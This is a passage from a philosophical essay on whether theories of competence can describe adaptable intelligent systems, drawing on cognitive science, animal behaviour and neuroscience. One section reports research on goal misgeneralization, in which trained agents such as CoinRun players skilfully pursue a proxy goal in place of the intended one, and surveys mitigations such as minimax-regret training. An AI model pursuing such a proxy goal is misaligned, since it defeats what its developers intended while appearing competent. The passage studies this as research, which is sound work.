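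One of his examples is grasping. Researchers once thought that a robot had to compute the object's three-dimensional shape, the final position of its finger joints and the movements that would get them there. But a robot whose hand yields on contact has much less to compute, because it can move its palm to the rough centre of the object and close its hand until it meets the surface. The right theory of what a robot must know to pick up a cup therefore depends on its hand, even if the cup and the goal are the same.

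Another example is a robot arm that draws circles with a pair of compasses. Its designer thinks of a circle as a set of points at the same distance from a centre. The arm draws this on flat paper but not on crumpled paper, where the distance along the surface varies from one point on the curve to another. If the arm had the designer's concept of equal distance and could sense the folds, it should be able to adjust for them. Kirsh concludes that a designer can't assume a machine shares her concepts just because it does the right thing in the conditions she built it for. She also has to know how it would behave in other conditions.

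He adds an old illustration from philosophy. Animals with hearts normally also have kidneys, so someone looking for hearts will pick out the same animals as someone looking for kidneys. Only an animal with one organ and not the other would reveal which concept a person was using. For the berry-eater, sweetness and energy go together in the same way until a sweet fruit without calories appears.

Kirsh also doubts that researchers can always describe what a learner knows without describing how it came to know it. A neural network can become competent at a task in many ways, and each may produce a different solution. Researchers may therefore have to train a network and examine it to find out what it knows. In systems that reason from remembered cases, the order in which the cases arrived can also matter.

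### The argument, premise by premise

These observations suggest an argument against theories of competence in general:

1. A theory of competence derives the right behaviour from a fixed goal and a fixed environment.
2. Environments change in ways that nobody listed beforehand.
3. After such a change, the derived behaviour no longer serves what the goal was for.
4. An intelligent system goes on serving what the goal was for.
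5. Therefore, a theory of competence does not describe an intelligent system.

Premise 1 fits the calculation about the two patches, which took both the goal and the length of each trip as given. However, the behaviour a theorist derives doesn't have to be a fixed routine. The same calculation supports the rule "go wherever you get the most energy per minute", which gives the right answer both before and after the rockfall, as long as the animal updates its estimate of the trip's length. The premise also combines a fixed goal with a fixed environment, and a failure could come from either.

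Premise 2, that environments change in unlisted ways, is true of the animal's valley. A careful theorist might allow for rockfalls, but few would think of a sweet fruit without calories. The premise is less true of some other tasks. Kirsh notes in the 1983 work that the legal moves in chess define every change that matters, and that the goals of geometry, vision and grammatical speech are also narrow. He therefore thinks that theories of knowledge suit these tasks much better than they suit everyday decisions.

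His example of an everyday decision is a buffet guest choosing between prawns and smoked salmon. She thinks about taste and health, but if she learns that the plates are porous and that she must hold hers in her lap, she also has to consider which food is likely to leak. Nobody would have put leaking on a list of relevant facts. Lange and Kording (2025), in *Causality in the human niche*, similarly distinguish complex environments, which can be closed, from open-ended ones, which can also produce things that are truly new. The argument is therefore stronger against a theory of everyday life than against a theory of chess.

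Premise 3 is too broad, because most unlisted changes are harmless. If a new kind of songbird moves into the valley, the animal can carry on as before. The premise holds only for changes that stop the animal's behavior from meeting its needs, such as the rockfall and the fruit without calories.

Premise 4 is also too strong. If every plant in the valley dies, an intelligent animal starves along with the others. This is one reason Wang counts sensible attempts to adapt as adaptation, even when they fail. The phrase "what the goal was for" is a more serious problem. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) observe in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* that evolution selects for reproductive success, but people tend to care more about things like food and love than about having as many descendants as possible. A couple who use contraception are not serving the function sexual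 desire evolved for, but this is not evidence that they lack intelligence. The premise is plausible only if the phrase refers to something the system itself seeks or needs.

Even if all four premises were true, they would show at most that a theory of competence leaves out something that an intelligent system has, which is weaker than the conclusion. A theory can leave something out and still be accurate, just as a street map can describe the streets accurately without explaining how surveyors keep it up to date. Chomsky could accept that a theory of competence is incomplete in this way, since he deliberately separated knowledge of a language from the other processes involved in using it.

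### Animals that follow a misleading cue

Some of the clearest evidence for premise 3 comes from evolutionary traps, in which a rapid change in the environment makes a once-reliable cue lead an animal into a harmful choice. In Western Australia, for example, male jewel beetles try to mate with discarded beer bottles. The glass is brown and shiny like a female's wing cases, and has small bumps that reflect light in a similar way. The males waste time and energy on the bottles, where ants sometimes attack them.

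Sea turtles usually hatch at night and crawl towards the brightest part of the horizon. On an unlit beach, this is normally the sea, because the water reflects the light of the sky while dunes and plants make the land look darker. Lamps behind the beach may draw the hatchlings inland, where many die from exhaustion, predators or traffic.

Sea turtle hatchlings crawl just as well on a lit beach as on a dark one, but on a lit beach they can no longer use brightness to find the sea. A theorist who assumed that their goal was to reach the sea would predict their direction correctly on unlit beaches and wrongly on lit ones. This supports the claim that behaviour suited to one environment can stop serving its purpose in another. But it is weak evidence about learning, because a hatchling makes this journey only once.

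### Trained agents that pursue the wrong goal

Biologists have to infer what an animal's behaviour evolved to do. Researchers who train an agent choose its reward, so they can check whether the agent's behaviour in new conditions still serves the purpose they intended.

*Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced CoinRun, a simple video game for testing how well agents perform on levels they did not train on. The agent's character starts at the far left of each level and must get past fixed and moving obstacles to reach a coin. Hitting an obstacle kills the character, and the coin is the only source of reward. A program generates the levels, so an agent can practise on a huge number of them, but the coin is always at the far right.

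Langosco and colleagues trained agents on such levels and then tested them on levels with the coin in a random place. The agents still handled the obstacles competently, but they generally ignored the coin and went to the end of the level. This is goal misgeneralization, in which an agent keeps its skills in new conditions but uses them to pursue a goal other than the intended one. In training, the goals "get the coin" and "go right" had led to the same behaviour, much as "has a heart" and "has kidneys" apply to the same animals.

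An agent's success rate can hide this. In a later experiment, *CoinRun* (2023), an agent trained for 200 million steps on 100,000 levels got the coin in 59.13% of the test levels. A baseline agent got it in 55.50%, since an agent can run into the coin by accident. The small difference may only mean that the trained agent was better at avoiding monsters and lava.

In another experiment by Langosco and colleagues, agents collected keys and used them to open chests, but received a reward only for opening chests. During training there were twice as many chests as keys, so every key was useful. When the researchers reversed the ratio, the agents routinely collected all the keys before opening the remaining chests, although this only delayed their reward. They kept pursuing a subgoal that had been useful in training, even when they had more keys than they could use.

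More varied training can prevent the problem. In CoinRun, it was much less common when Langosco and colleagues placed the coin randomly in just 2% of the training levels. When *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment with coins spread over the last fifth of each level, the agent learned to collect coins anywhere. But agents that Langosco and colleagues trained to find cheese in the top right corner of a maze still used the corner as a guide until the cheese could appear in quite a large region.

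Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, explain why a few examples that separate the cheese from the corner may not be enough to teach an agent to seek the cheese. Suppose an agent can score between 0 and 1 in each maze, and the cheese is away from its usual corner in 1% of the training mazes. An agent that always goes to the corner loses at most 1 point in each of those mazes, which lowers its average by at most 0.01. If training stops when the average is within 0.01 of the best possible score, it may produce an agent that ignores the cheese.

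They then tested this in three small maze games, varying the share of levels that distinguished the intended goal from the wrong one from 0.001% to 10%. With standard training, agents in two of the games pursued the wrong goal until the share reached about 10%. In the third, about 1% was enough to prevent this. An agent can therefore learn the wrong goal even if its training included situations that distinguished the two.

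Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, studied how an agent's training history affects the goals it pursues. They trained 108 agents to find coloured shapes in mazes. Twelve agents trained on a single target, such as a red cross, and the other 96 trained on one target and then another. They then put each agent in mazes with two objects, using 276 different pairs, and recorded which object it reached first.

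The agents had never had to choose between these objects, but their choices were fairly consistent. Brown and Young gave each object a score for each agent, and the scores correctly predicted the agent's more frequent choice in about 90% of held-out pairs. Agents trained on one target and then another often still favoured features of the first, even when the second didn't share them. If the two targets shared a feature, the order of training could significantly change the agent's final preferences.

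These results support Kirsh's claim that history matters, but they also suggest that its effects can be predictable. Brown and Young built a simple model of how preferences develop during training. They fitted it only to agents with one target, but it also predicted the preferences of agents with two. So researchers who know how a network was trained may sometimes be able to predict what it will pursue without training one themselves. A version of the model that ignored the order of training did almost as well, so order explained only a small part of the differences between agents.

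The features an agent picks up also depend on the experiment. Brown and Young's agents tended to generalise by shape more than by colour. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find a yellow line and then offered it a yellow gem and a red line. It went to the yellow gem 89% of the time.

Sometimes researchers can spot the problem before conditions change. *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026) describes an agent whose rules form a decision tree that people can read. The agent had trained on a grid where the goal and some lava were always in the same places. Its rules solved that layout, but they showed that the agent had not learned to find the goal in other positions.

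This research is good evidence for premise 3, that behaviour suited to one environment may not serve the intended purpose in another. It is much weaker evidence about what intelligent systems do after a change, because most of these agents had stopped learning before the test. One agent in *CoinRun* kept learning on the test levels without any information about reward, and it went back for the coin in a situation where the standard agent stayed stuck.

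### Can a theory cover the changes in advance?

A defender of competence theories can reply that a theory doesn't have to assume a single set of circumstances. It can include a conditional plan, such as "take the path along the stream, but if rocks block it, go over the hill". With enough conditions, the plan could cover rockfalls, dead patches and sweet fruits without calories.

The usual answer is that a theorist can write conditions only for changes she has foreseen. The work of Abdel Sadek and colleagues shows both how much a conditional plan can achieve and what its limits are. They studied a training method that focuses on an agent's regret, the difference between its score in a level and the best possible score. An adversary, usually another program, looks for levels where the regret is high, and the agent trains on those. If the agent ignores the cheese, the adversary will choose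 mazes where ignoring it leaves the agent's score furthest below the best possible.

They proved that an agent that comes close enough to minimising its worst-case regret will score nearly as well as possible on any mix of levels from the specified set. The guarantee doesn't cover levels outside that set. In practice, the method also depended on the adversary finding the right levels. If the cheese was always in the corner in the training levels, the adversary could expose the mistake only if it could edit levels to move the cheese. The designers therefore had to provide a way to generate the kind of maze that mattered, though they didn't have to foresee every maze.

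A conditional plan is better if its conditions refer to failure instead of to particular causes of failure, as in "if you stop finding food, try something else". This rule covers rockfalls, floods and fallen trees without mentioning any of them. The cybernetician W. Ross Ashby designed a mechanism that works on this principle. The answer that a plan covers only foreseen changes therefore holds for lists of circumstances but not for rules like this one. However, the rule works only if the system can detect that it is failing, which the berry-eater can't do with the sweet fruit.

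A creature can also keep an old plan working by changing its surroundings. In a paper on how animals and people adapt their environments, Kirsh notes that a creature can be designed to do only so many tasks well. Creatures that can redesign their environments therefore have an advantage over those that can only adapt to them. If the berry-eater could clear the rocks from the path, it would not need a plan for blocked paths.

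### Which goal stays fixed

Another objection is that the argument uses "goal" in more than one sense. Lange and Kording give the example of someone cycling to meet a friend when her tyre goes flat. Her immediate goal may become fixing the bicycle, and she starts to think about how its parts work, which she could ignore while planning her route. They present this as a case of goals changing over time, but she wants to fix the tyre because she still wants to meet her friend. Fixing it is a new subgoal that serves her unchanged goal. If the friend called to cancel, she might leave the repair until the next day.

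In the calculation about the two patches, the goal of gaining energy as fast as possible stayed the same, but the best choice switched from the far patch to the near one because the trip had become longer. The error was in the fixed description of the environment, not in the goal. The argument against competence theories can make a similar shift seem like a failure of fixed goals if the "fixed goal" in premise 1 is a particular berry patch rather than energy.

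This suggests that theorists should describe goals broadly. Lange and Kording make a related point about hunger: it largely doesn't matter what, where or how someone eats. A broad goal can therefore survive many changes in the means of achieving it, but it predicts little by itself. An animal whose goal is to stay alive might do almost anything, so the theorist has to add details about its surroundings and what it knows, and these details can go out of date.

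Broad goals also make it easier to protect a theory from counterevidence. After an agent runs past the coin, a theorist can say that its goal was to move right. That may be true, but the explanation is useful only if it also predicts what the agent will do in the next new level. Langosco and colleagues ran further tests of this kind to see whether the agent was moving right or heading for the wall at the end of the level. The results favoured moving right.

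The argument holds only as a claim about the means a system uses to reach its goal. A theory of competence that fixes both the goal and the environment describes what a system should do only while that environment lasts. To describe an intelligent system in a changing world, the theory must also explain how the system notices that its means have stopped working and finds others. This is a reason to extend theories of competence, but the goal can stay fixed.

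The case for revisable proxies is weaker. Evolutionary traps and CoinRun show that a system can skilfully follow a signal that no longer serves its purpose. But someone who knows that a sweetener has no calories can still enjoy the taste and choose a proper meal. An intelligent system may therefore need to be able to overrule a misleading proxy, but not necessarily to change it.

The argument does not support the claim that final goals must be revisable, because premise 4 assumes that an intelligent system has some purpose that it keeps serving when conditions change.

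## Built-in operations and adaptive thought

A theory of competence usually takes a system's basic operations for granted, along with its goal. Psychologists and AI researchers explain complex abilities as combinations of simple operations that the system can perform from the start and that learning does not change. If intelligence requires adaptability, these operations could be as much of an obstacle as a fixed goal. Whether they are depends on what is built in and whether experience can change it.

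### Operations, responses and evaluative signals

A cook picks up a dish straight from the oven. Her hand jerks back, the burn hurts, and she remembers that there is a cloth by the sink. People might call something in each of these events "hardwired", but in different senses. The jerk is a fixed response, in which a particular stimulus produces a particular movement. The pain is an evaluative signal, which marks the situation as bad without specifying what to do about it. Remembering the cloth relies on basic operations, such as storing and retrieving memories, which she uses in every kind of thought.

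A fixed response leaves the least room for adaptation because it determines what the system does, whereas pain only marks an outcome as bad and leaves open how to avoid it. A cook moving a hot dish can use a cloth, wait for the dish to cool or ask someone else to carry it, and she will know that any of these has worked because she feels no pain. She can also override the response while still feeling the pain, for example by holding on to the dish when she is halfway to the table so that she doesn't drop the dinner.

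Basic operations restrict behaviour least of all. A computer that can do little more than copy, compare and jump between instructions can run any program, much as 26 letters can spell any English sentence. But an operation can have limits. *The Modularity of Mind* (Fodor, 1983) discusses George Miller's finding that people can repeat only about seven unrelated items after hearing a list once. The far more natural explanation is that memory is a mechanism with a limited capacity. In theory, people might instead be born believing that they should learn seven items and forget the rest, but Fodor thinks nobody would take that seriously. A person can't be argued out of a capacity limit as she could be argued out of a belief.

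### Pylyshyn's test

Psychologists need basic operations because an explanation that breaks a task into parts has to stop somewhere. *Using Functional Analysis to Explain Cognition*, a textbook chapter, gives the example of sawing a plank, which Miller and his colleagues described as a loop of checking whether the wood is in two pieces and, if not, continuing to saw. Sawing consists of pulling and pushing, each of which is another loop. The philosopher Gilbert Ryle objected that explaining one mental process by others in this way never ends. The usual answer is that the parts must get simpler until the theorist reaches operations that physical causes explain directly. These operations, called primitives, make up the system's functional architecture, which resembles the programming language built into a computer.

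Theorists can easily avoid explaining an awkward ability by declaring it a primitive, or built-in operation. In *Computation and cognition* (1980), the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn proposed a test to prevent this. Under his test, a process belongs to the fixed architecture only if goals, beliefs and other knowledge can't influence it.

Suppose people take longer to shift their attention between two places on an imagined map when the places are further apart. One explanation is that mental images occupy a kind of inner space, and that scanning this space is a built-in operation. To test this, a researcher measures how long the shifts take, changes something the participants believe or want that is relevant to the task, and measures again. For example, she might ask them to imagine a light that goes out in one place and comes on in the other at the same moment. If distance no longer affects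 the times, the earlier delay probably came from what the participants know about movement across real distances, so scanning is not a built-in operation. If distance still affects the times, she has to try changing other relevant beliefs, because one failure to remove the effect shows very little.

The change must also make sense given the new belief. Strong coffee might speed up the shifts too, but not because of anything the participants had learned about maps. Pylyshyn calls a process cognitively penetrable if beliefs and goals change how it works in this rational way. Most of what people do is penetrable. *Is vision continuous with cognition?*, by Pylyshyn, includes the examples of solving a crossword and working out what caused a noise outside the window. Telling someone that the neighbours have bought a dog changes how she explains the noise.

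The test can rule out a process as a primitive, but can't confirm that it is one. Pylyshyn argues that early vision, which computes the three-dimensional shapes of surfaces, is not affected by beliefs. But these computations are complicated, so early vision must have simpler parts and can't itself be a primitive.

A process that passes the test doesn't have to be permanent either. Pylyshyn's *What has language to do with perception?* distinguishes the fixed architecture from knowledge, which can change freely, and from "compiled skills", which change gradually with learning but whose parts the rest of the system can't access. Touch-typing is a plausible example. A typist who reads that two keys have swapped places believes it immediately, but she may take weeks to adjust her typing. Even the architecture may be fixed only relative to the rest of the system. Newell identified it with brain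 structures that change relatively slowly.

### Perception that ignores what the perceiver knows

Fodor applied a similar idea to whole systems, which he called modules. A module deals with a narrow subject, such as faces or the grammar of sentences, and works fast and automatically. Its most important feature is informational encapsulation, which means it can use only its input and the information it stores itself. The standard example is the Müller-Lyer illusion, in which two equal lines appear to differ in length because of the arrowheads at their ends. The lines still look unequal to someone who has just measured them.

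Encapsulation requires more than being unaffected by beliefs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Modularity of Mind* (2009) illustrates the difference with the McGurk effect. People who watch a speaker's mouth form "ga" while hearing "ba" often perceive "da". Speech perception therefore draws on vision, but it might still be unaffected by what the listener believes.

Fodor thought only the systems that supply thought with information, such as perception and language, were modules. He thought forming beliefs could not be modular, because almost anything a person knows may be relevant to almost anything else. A botanical discovery could in principle bear on a question in astronomy. On this view, perception is rigid but thought is flexible, so a person can adapt to a misleading appearance without getting rid of it. For example, a carpenter who sees the equal lines of the Müller-Lyer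 illusion as unequal can still cut two boards to the same length.

Many psychologists have doubted that perception is so rigid. In the 1940s and 1950s, Jerome Bruner and others reported that hungry people were more likely to see food, and that poor children judged coins to be larger than richer children did. Later studies found that grey photographs of objects with a familiar colour seem slightly tinted. Context also affects how people hear speech. When a cough replaces the first sound of a word in "the _eel is on the axle", listeners hear "wheel", but if the sentence ends in "orange", they hear "peel".

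It is hard to show that people's knowledge has changed what they see or hear, and not just what they report. Stokes and Bergeron, in *Modular architectures and informational encapsulation*, list four alternative explanations that sceptics offer: participants may have misremembered what they saw, looked at a different part of it, or judged it differently although it looked the same, or their perceptual system may have adjusted itself without influence from belief. In one experiment, people who had thrown a heavy ball at a target gave larger estimates of its distance than people who had thrown a light one. The effect disappeared in a follow-up study when participants were told to go only by how the distance looked, which suggests that effort had changed their judgement and not their vision.

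Stokes and Bergeron nevertheless think that some cases can't be explained in any of these four ways. They also point out that Pylyshyn could be right about early vision even if belief affects a later stage of seeing. The dispute is therefore partly about how much of perception is unaffected by belief. The illusion is good evidence that some of it is, but adaptability depends more on whether the perceiver can act on what she knows instead of on how things look.

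### Robots without central reasoning

For Pylyshyn and Fodor, the adaptable part of the mind is a reasoner that uses fixed equipment. The roboticist Rodney Brooks took the opposite approach in the 1980s and built robots with no central reasoner. *Today the earwig, tomorrow man* (Kirsh, 1991) explains this approach sympathetically before criticising it.

Brooks's robots consist of layers, each of which links a few sensors to one activity, such as wandering or avoiding obstacles. The designer gets the simplest layer working reliably and then adds others on top. No layer keeps a map or model of the world, because the robot can look again whenever it needs information. Fixed connections determine which layer takes precedence. For example, the layer that stops the robot overrides the one that moves it forward when something appears close ahead. An insect built like this would feed when it sensed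 sugar, flee when a predator came close and wander the rest of the time. It would seem to choose between goals, although nothing inside it compared them.

Brooks believed that about 97% of human activity works without concepts. Kirsh agrees that control without concepts can achieve a surprising amount, and uses jigsaw puzzles to explain when it works. Solving a jigsaw takes careful looking but little thought. A player can tell whether a piece fits by looking at the gap and trying the piece, and she doesn't need to plan ahead because a correct move never spoils a later one.

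Making tea for guests, by contrast, requires the host to know how many people are coming, check that there are enough cups, and arrange the tray so that it can be carried safely to the sitting room. Much of what matters is out of sight or in the future. Kirsh adds that people can take advice. Someone who hears that a friend has broken his legs will expect to see crutches and can recognise him from a distance. A robot whose layers respond only to what its sensors detect has no obvious way to use such news.

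Two of Kirsh's other objections bear directly on adaptability. First, a robot that finds drink cans by looking for a streak of red and a shiny curve may be unable to pick up a coffee cup, even though the task is essentially the same. Its designer could add another layer for cups, but then the designer has done the adapting. Second, a robot that responds to failure by falling back on a simpler behaviour will stay out of trouble, but it won't find the cause. A radio repairer whose usual fixes don't work can reason about what might be wrong inside the set. A silent radio may have any of a dozen faults, so the symptom alone doesn't determine the remedy.

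Kirsh also doubts that a fixed order of precedence could manage many desires. He imagines a household robot that opens the refrigerator and acts on its strongest need. This works for weighing hunger against thirst, but less well for someone who would skip a dull breakfast for a five-course lunch and who also cares about her diet and who she eats with.

These objections show what a system must be able to do but leave open how it does so. Kirsh allows that a machine might have concepts without containing anything that looks like a symbol. A neural network that had learned what cans and cups have in common would meet the objection about new objects, even if no one could find the concept "graspable" inside it. Kirsh also concedes that the 97% figure depends on how one counts activities. The objections apply mainly to a system made up entirely of fixed responses in a fixed order. They do not rule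 out using some fixed responses, since the host who plans the tea can leave the pouring to habit.

### The wasp that checks her burrow

The best-known evidence that built-in behaviour is inflexible comes from a digger wasp of the genus *Sphex*. The wasp paralyses a cricket to feed her young, drags it to her burrow and leaves it at the entrance while she inspects the inside. If an experimenter moves the cricket a few inches during the inspection, she drags it back to the entrance and inspects the burrow again. In the popular version of the story, this can go on forever, and one wasp repeated the inspection forty times. The writer Douglas Hofstadter coined the word "sphexish" for behaviour that looks intelligent but is mechanical, and the philosopher Daniel Dennett used the story for three decades.

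*The Sphex story* (Keijzer, 2013) traced the anecdote to the French naturalist Henri Fabre, who did the experiment in the 1870s. Fabre did move one wasp's cricket forty times, and other wasps in the same colony were just as stubborn. But in a second colony some distance away, after two or three repetitions, a wasp took the cricket by its antennae and dragged it straight in. Her neighbours did the same, some sooner than others. The next day, wasps in another place repeated the routine every time.

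The American naturalists George and Elizabeth Peckham later found that their wasp also stopped inspecting after a number of trials. A popular biology book of 1931 reported their result and Fabre's in a single paragraph. Keijzer suggests that the engineer Dean Wooldridge used this book as his source when he retold Fabre's result in 1963. Wooldridge left out the Peckhams' result and Fabre's name. Philosophers and cognitive scientists then copied his version for decades without checking it.

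Keijzer's history undermines the story as evidence that insects are rigid, but it does not show that the wasps understood what was happening. A wasp whose tendency to inspect weakened with each repetition would also eventually drag the cricket in. Experience would still have changed a built-in behaviour, which the popular version rules out.

### Eyes that point the wrong way

Experiments that disturb an animal's vision provide a stricter test, because the animal's built-in responses become wrong all at once. The neurobiologist Roger Sperry described a series of them in 1957. In fishes and amphibians, a severed optic nerve grows back. When Sperry crossed the nerves so that each eye connected to the wrong side of the brain, a frog that saw a fly on its left struck at the corresponding point on its right, and continued to do so indefinitely. Turning the eyeball in its socket caused other errors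 of aim, which were also permanent. In a related experiment, Nancy Miner rotated a piece of skin from a tadpole's trunk by 180 degrees. When the grown frog felt a tickle on its back, it scratched its belly.

People cope much better with similar changes. Hoffmann (2005) recounts in *Visual adaptation* that the psychologist George Stratton spent eight days in the 1890s wearing goggles that turned his view upside down. At first he could handle objects more easily with his eyes shut, but by the last two days the conflict between his hands and his eyes had gone. The world sometimes seemed to him to be the right way up, but later researchers have suggested that he exaggerated this, so the recovery of his movements is better established than any change in how things looked.

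Active movement seems important for this kind of adjustment. In an experiment by Richard Held and Sanford Freedman, people wore prisms that shifted their view to one side. Some moved their own arms towards a target, while an outside force moved the others' arms. After the prisms came off, only those who had moved their own arms made errors in the opposite direction, which showed that they had adapted.

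Mammals can't always correct their built-in responses. Sperry also crossed the nerves of rats' hind feet, so that a shock to the right foot made the rat pull back its left foot, and prolonged retraining did not correct the error. The difference between mammals and frogs therefore depends partly on which response is disturbed and how. Goggles, for example, leave the nerves in place and change only what reaches them. Experience can also shape some of a frog's wiring during development, even though the adult's aim stays wrong. According to *Abnormal visual input leads to development of abnormal axon trajectories in frogs*, turning one eye of a tadpole changes the layout of a pathway that carries signals from that eye to the same side of the brain.

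Even a textbook reflex can change. The vestibulo-ocular reflex turns the eyes in the opposite direction to the head, so a person can read a sign while shaking her head. The balance organs of the inner ear drive the reflex, so it works in the dark. If a person wears goggles that swap left and right, the reflex makes the blur worse, because the eyes now need to move in the same direction as the head. After eight minutes of reversed vision, the human reflex is about 20% weaker. In 1976, the physiologists Gonshor and Melvill Jones found that it had roughly reversed after four weeks, though they had this result from only one volunteer. They measured his reflex in darkness, so he could not have been steering his eyes by sight.

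*Novel visuomotor adaptation paradigm reveals a role of visual cortex* (Jones and Scanziani, 2026) suggests how a mammal's brain might make such corrections. During development, the superior colliculus, a part of the midbrain found in some form in all vertebrates, lines up a map of what an animal sees with a map of the movements that turn it towards things. Jones and Scanziani fitted freely moving mice with prism goggles that shifted their whole view, and gave them a task that required them to turn towards what they saw. The mice gradually adapted. When Jones and Scanziani damaged the primary visual cortex before fitting the goggles, normal adaptation broke down.

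This fits the idea that the cortex, which is much larger in mammals, adjusts the innate behaviour that older parts of the brain produce. The US National Eye Institute's *Visual cortex plays role in plasticity of eye movement reflex* (2016) reports a similar role for the visual cortex in an eye reflex. But the damage could also have disrupted adaptation by making it harder for the mice to see how far they had missed, so Jones and Scanziani claim only that the visual cortex may play a part in generating the change.

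### Closed to belief but open to experience

The man in the reversing goggles knew from the start that they swapped left and right, but his reflex took weeks to change. If belief could have corrected the reflex, it would have changed at once. It therefore changed through experience rather than through what he believed. Whether a process responds to beliefs is separate from whether experience can lastingly change it, and all four combinations occur.

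| | Experience changes it lastingly | Experience does not change it lastingly |
|---|---|---|
| **Beliefs change it** | A healthy person's skill at crosswords | The reasoning of someone with severe amnesia, who uses what she hears and then forgets it |
| **Beliefs do not change it** | The human eye reflex under reversed vision | The aim of an adult frog with a rotated eye |

The Müller-Lyer illusion probably belongs in the same category as the eye reflex. Adults in Western societies are more susceptible to it than adults in many other societies, and hunter-gatherers from the Kalahari are nearly immune. People's surroundings seem to affect how they see the lines, even though measuring the lines does not. The philosopher Robert McCauley and the anthropologist Joseph Henrich, who drew attention to these findings, warn that the surroundings may matter only during childhood. If so, experience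 shapes the process in childhood but does not change it afterward.

The philosopher Paul Churchland cited people's adaptation to inverting goggles as evidence that cognition penetrates perception over time. Fodor replied that the perceptual system was adjusting itself, without any contribution from the wearer's beliefs. His reply is plausible, but if he is right, a module can adapt even when beliefs cannot influence it.

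Because beliefs could not change the reflex, it took weeks to adjust to a fact the cook already knew. But this is also useful, because beliefs can be false. If someone convinced the cook that a hot dish was cool, it would still hurt her. A process that changes only through repeated experience is slow to correct, but it is also less likely to be thrown off by a false belief.

### Does something have to stay fixed?

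Some philosophers have also concluded from the need for built-in operations that adaptation is impossible unless something never changes. Suppose the berry-eating animal follows the rule "take the path along the stream". If it drops this rule after a rockfall, something must govern that change, perhaps the rule "give up any path that fails twice". That rule may also change. In a valley where paths often flood for a day, the animal might learn to wait for five failures, but then something must govern how it changes the number. Either the series of rules goes on for ever, which no finite animal could manage, or it ends in a rule that nothing revises.

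This argument leaves out the possibility that rules can be used to revise one another. Many constitutions contain a procedure for amending them, and in some the procedure also applies to itself. A parliament could use a two-thirds vote to raise the requirement to three-quarters, and later use a three-quarters vote to lower it again. Every clause can then be amended without an endless series of higher constitutions.

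The argument also assumes that whatever revises a rule is itself a rule. Fodor gives a reason to doubt this when he observes that knowledge doesn't lead to behaviour through its content alone. Someone may know facts about numbers from which it follows that 7 plus 12 is 19, but she also needs a mechanism to get from those facts to the answer. Another fact would not help, because she would need a mechanism to use that one too. Similarly, a connection between two nerve cells can strengthen because of their chemistry, without an instruction specifying when. The series ends in a physical process, as Ryle's did, and physical processes can change through growth, injury or wear.

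Whenever a system revises part of itself, something has to carry out the revision and work reliably until it is done. A parliament, for example, must follow its current voting procedure to amend that procedure. The system also needs a way to compare results before and after the revision, or it couldn't tell an improvement from a random change. But different parts can play these roles at different times, so it doesn't follow that any one part must stay the same for life. "Fixed" need only mean slow to change compared with whatever is being revised, which is how Newell described the architecture of the brain.

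### Fixed steps and unfixed paths

Wang's reasoning system, NARS, shows how much can vary on top of a fixed base. He designed it to meet his own definition of intelligence, as adaptation with insufficient knowledge and resources. Its rules of inference are built in, and so is its way of measuring evidence. Each belief has a frequency, the share of the evidence that supports it, and a confidence, which depends on how much evidence there is:

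frequency = supporting evidence ÷ total evidence

confidence = total evidence ÷ (total evidence + 1)

Suppose the system controls a robot version of the berry-eater, which has found berries at a patch on 9 visits out of 10. Its belief that the patch has berries has a frequency of 0.9 and a confidence of 10/11, or about 0.91. If the next five visits yield nothing, the frequency falls to 9/15, or 0.6, and the confidence rises to 15/16, or about 0.94. The system revises its belief without changing its formulas. Because confidence never reaches 1, new evidence can always change the belief again.

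The system's route to an answer isn't fixed either. At each step, it picks a task and a relevant belief, favouring those with higher priority, and applies whichever rules fit the pair. The priorities change with its results and whatever else it is working on, so it may solve the same problem differently at different times. Nobody has written a procedure for that problem in advance. The rules aren't specific to berries or paths, so they still apply after a rockfall.

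Built-in rules let a system adapt only if they suit the kinds of change it will meet. If the system only pooled evidence, as in this example, a patch that had borne fruit on each of 100 visits would have to be bare on another 100 before the frequency fell to 0.5. A designer would have to add a way to give less weight to old evidence.

### A brain that learns and a brain that steers

In the series *Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety* (2022), AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes proposes that about 96% of the human brain by volume, including the cortex and the cerebellum, "learns from scratch", meaning that it starts life with no useful knowledge of the world. The rest, mainly the brainstem and the hypothalamus, is a largely innate "steering subsystem". It contains reflexes and produces signals such as pain and hunger, which train the learning part.

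Suppose the cook touched a hot oven door as a toddler. Her steering subsystem pulled her hand away and produced pain, although it contained no concept of an oven. Her learning subsystem gradually learned to predict the pain from the sight of the door. Later, just thinking about touching it put her off. The evaluative signal stayed the same, but she learned about ovens, and eventually about cloths, from experience.

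Byrnes allows for innate learning rules and an innate plan of which regions connect to which, even in the part of the brain that learns from scratch. In this respect his model resembles Wang's system, which has fixed operations but changeable content. Unlike Wang's system, the brain in Byrnes's model also has innate signals that determine what the learning is for.

One objection is that the cortex may start with some content. Chomsky holds that children are born with information about what human languages can be like, and Fodor found parts of this account very persuasive. Children everywhere go through similar stages at similar ages, with single words at about 12 months and complex grammar at about 24. But a shared way of learning could also produce this pattern. Language models have further weakened the case for innate grammar because they learn grammar from text without having any built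 in, although they need far more language than any child hears.

A different weakness is that Sperry's conclusion almost reverses Byrnes's proportions. Sperry concluded that growth lays down most of the brain's circuits in precise patterns, and that learning makes only minute changes, probably in the highest centres. However, his evidence came mainly from fishes and amphibians, and from circuits that locate things in space or on the skin. Byrnes would assign much of what these circuits do to the steering subsystem, so Sperry's work is better evidence that an innate part exists than of how large it is in humans.

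The goggle experiments suggest that the border between the two parts is less clear than the model implies. The vestibulo-ocular reflex runs through the brainstem, which also contains the superior colliculus, so both would count as steering. Yet experience can retune the reflex, and the visual cortex seems to help mice adjust where they turn. The model therefore needs an account of which steering outputs the learning part can adjust, though this doesn't refute Byrnes, who describes the steering subsystem as only largely innate. Recalibrating eye movements helps an animal reach its goals, but if the learning part could turn down pain just as easily, it could remove the signal that teaches it to avoid injury.

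## How a system keeps a fixed demand while changing its means

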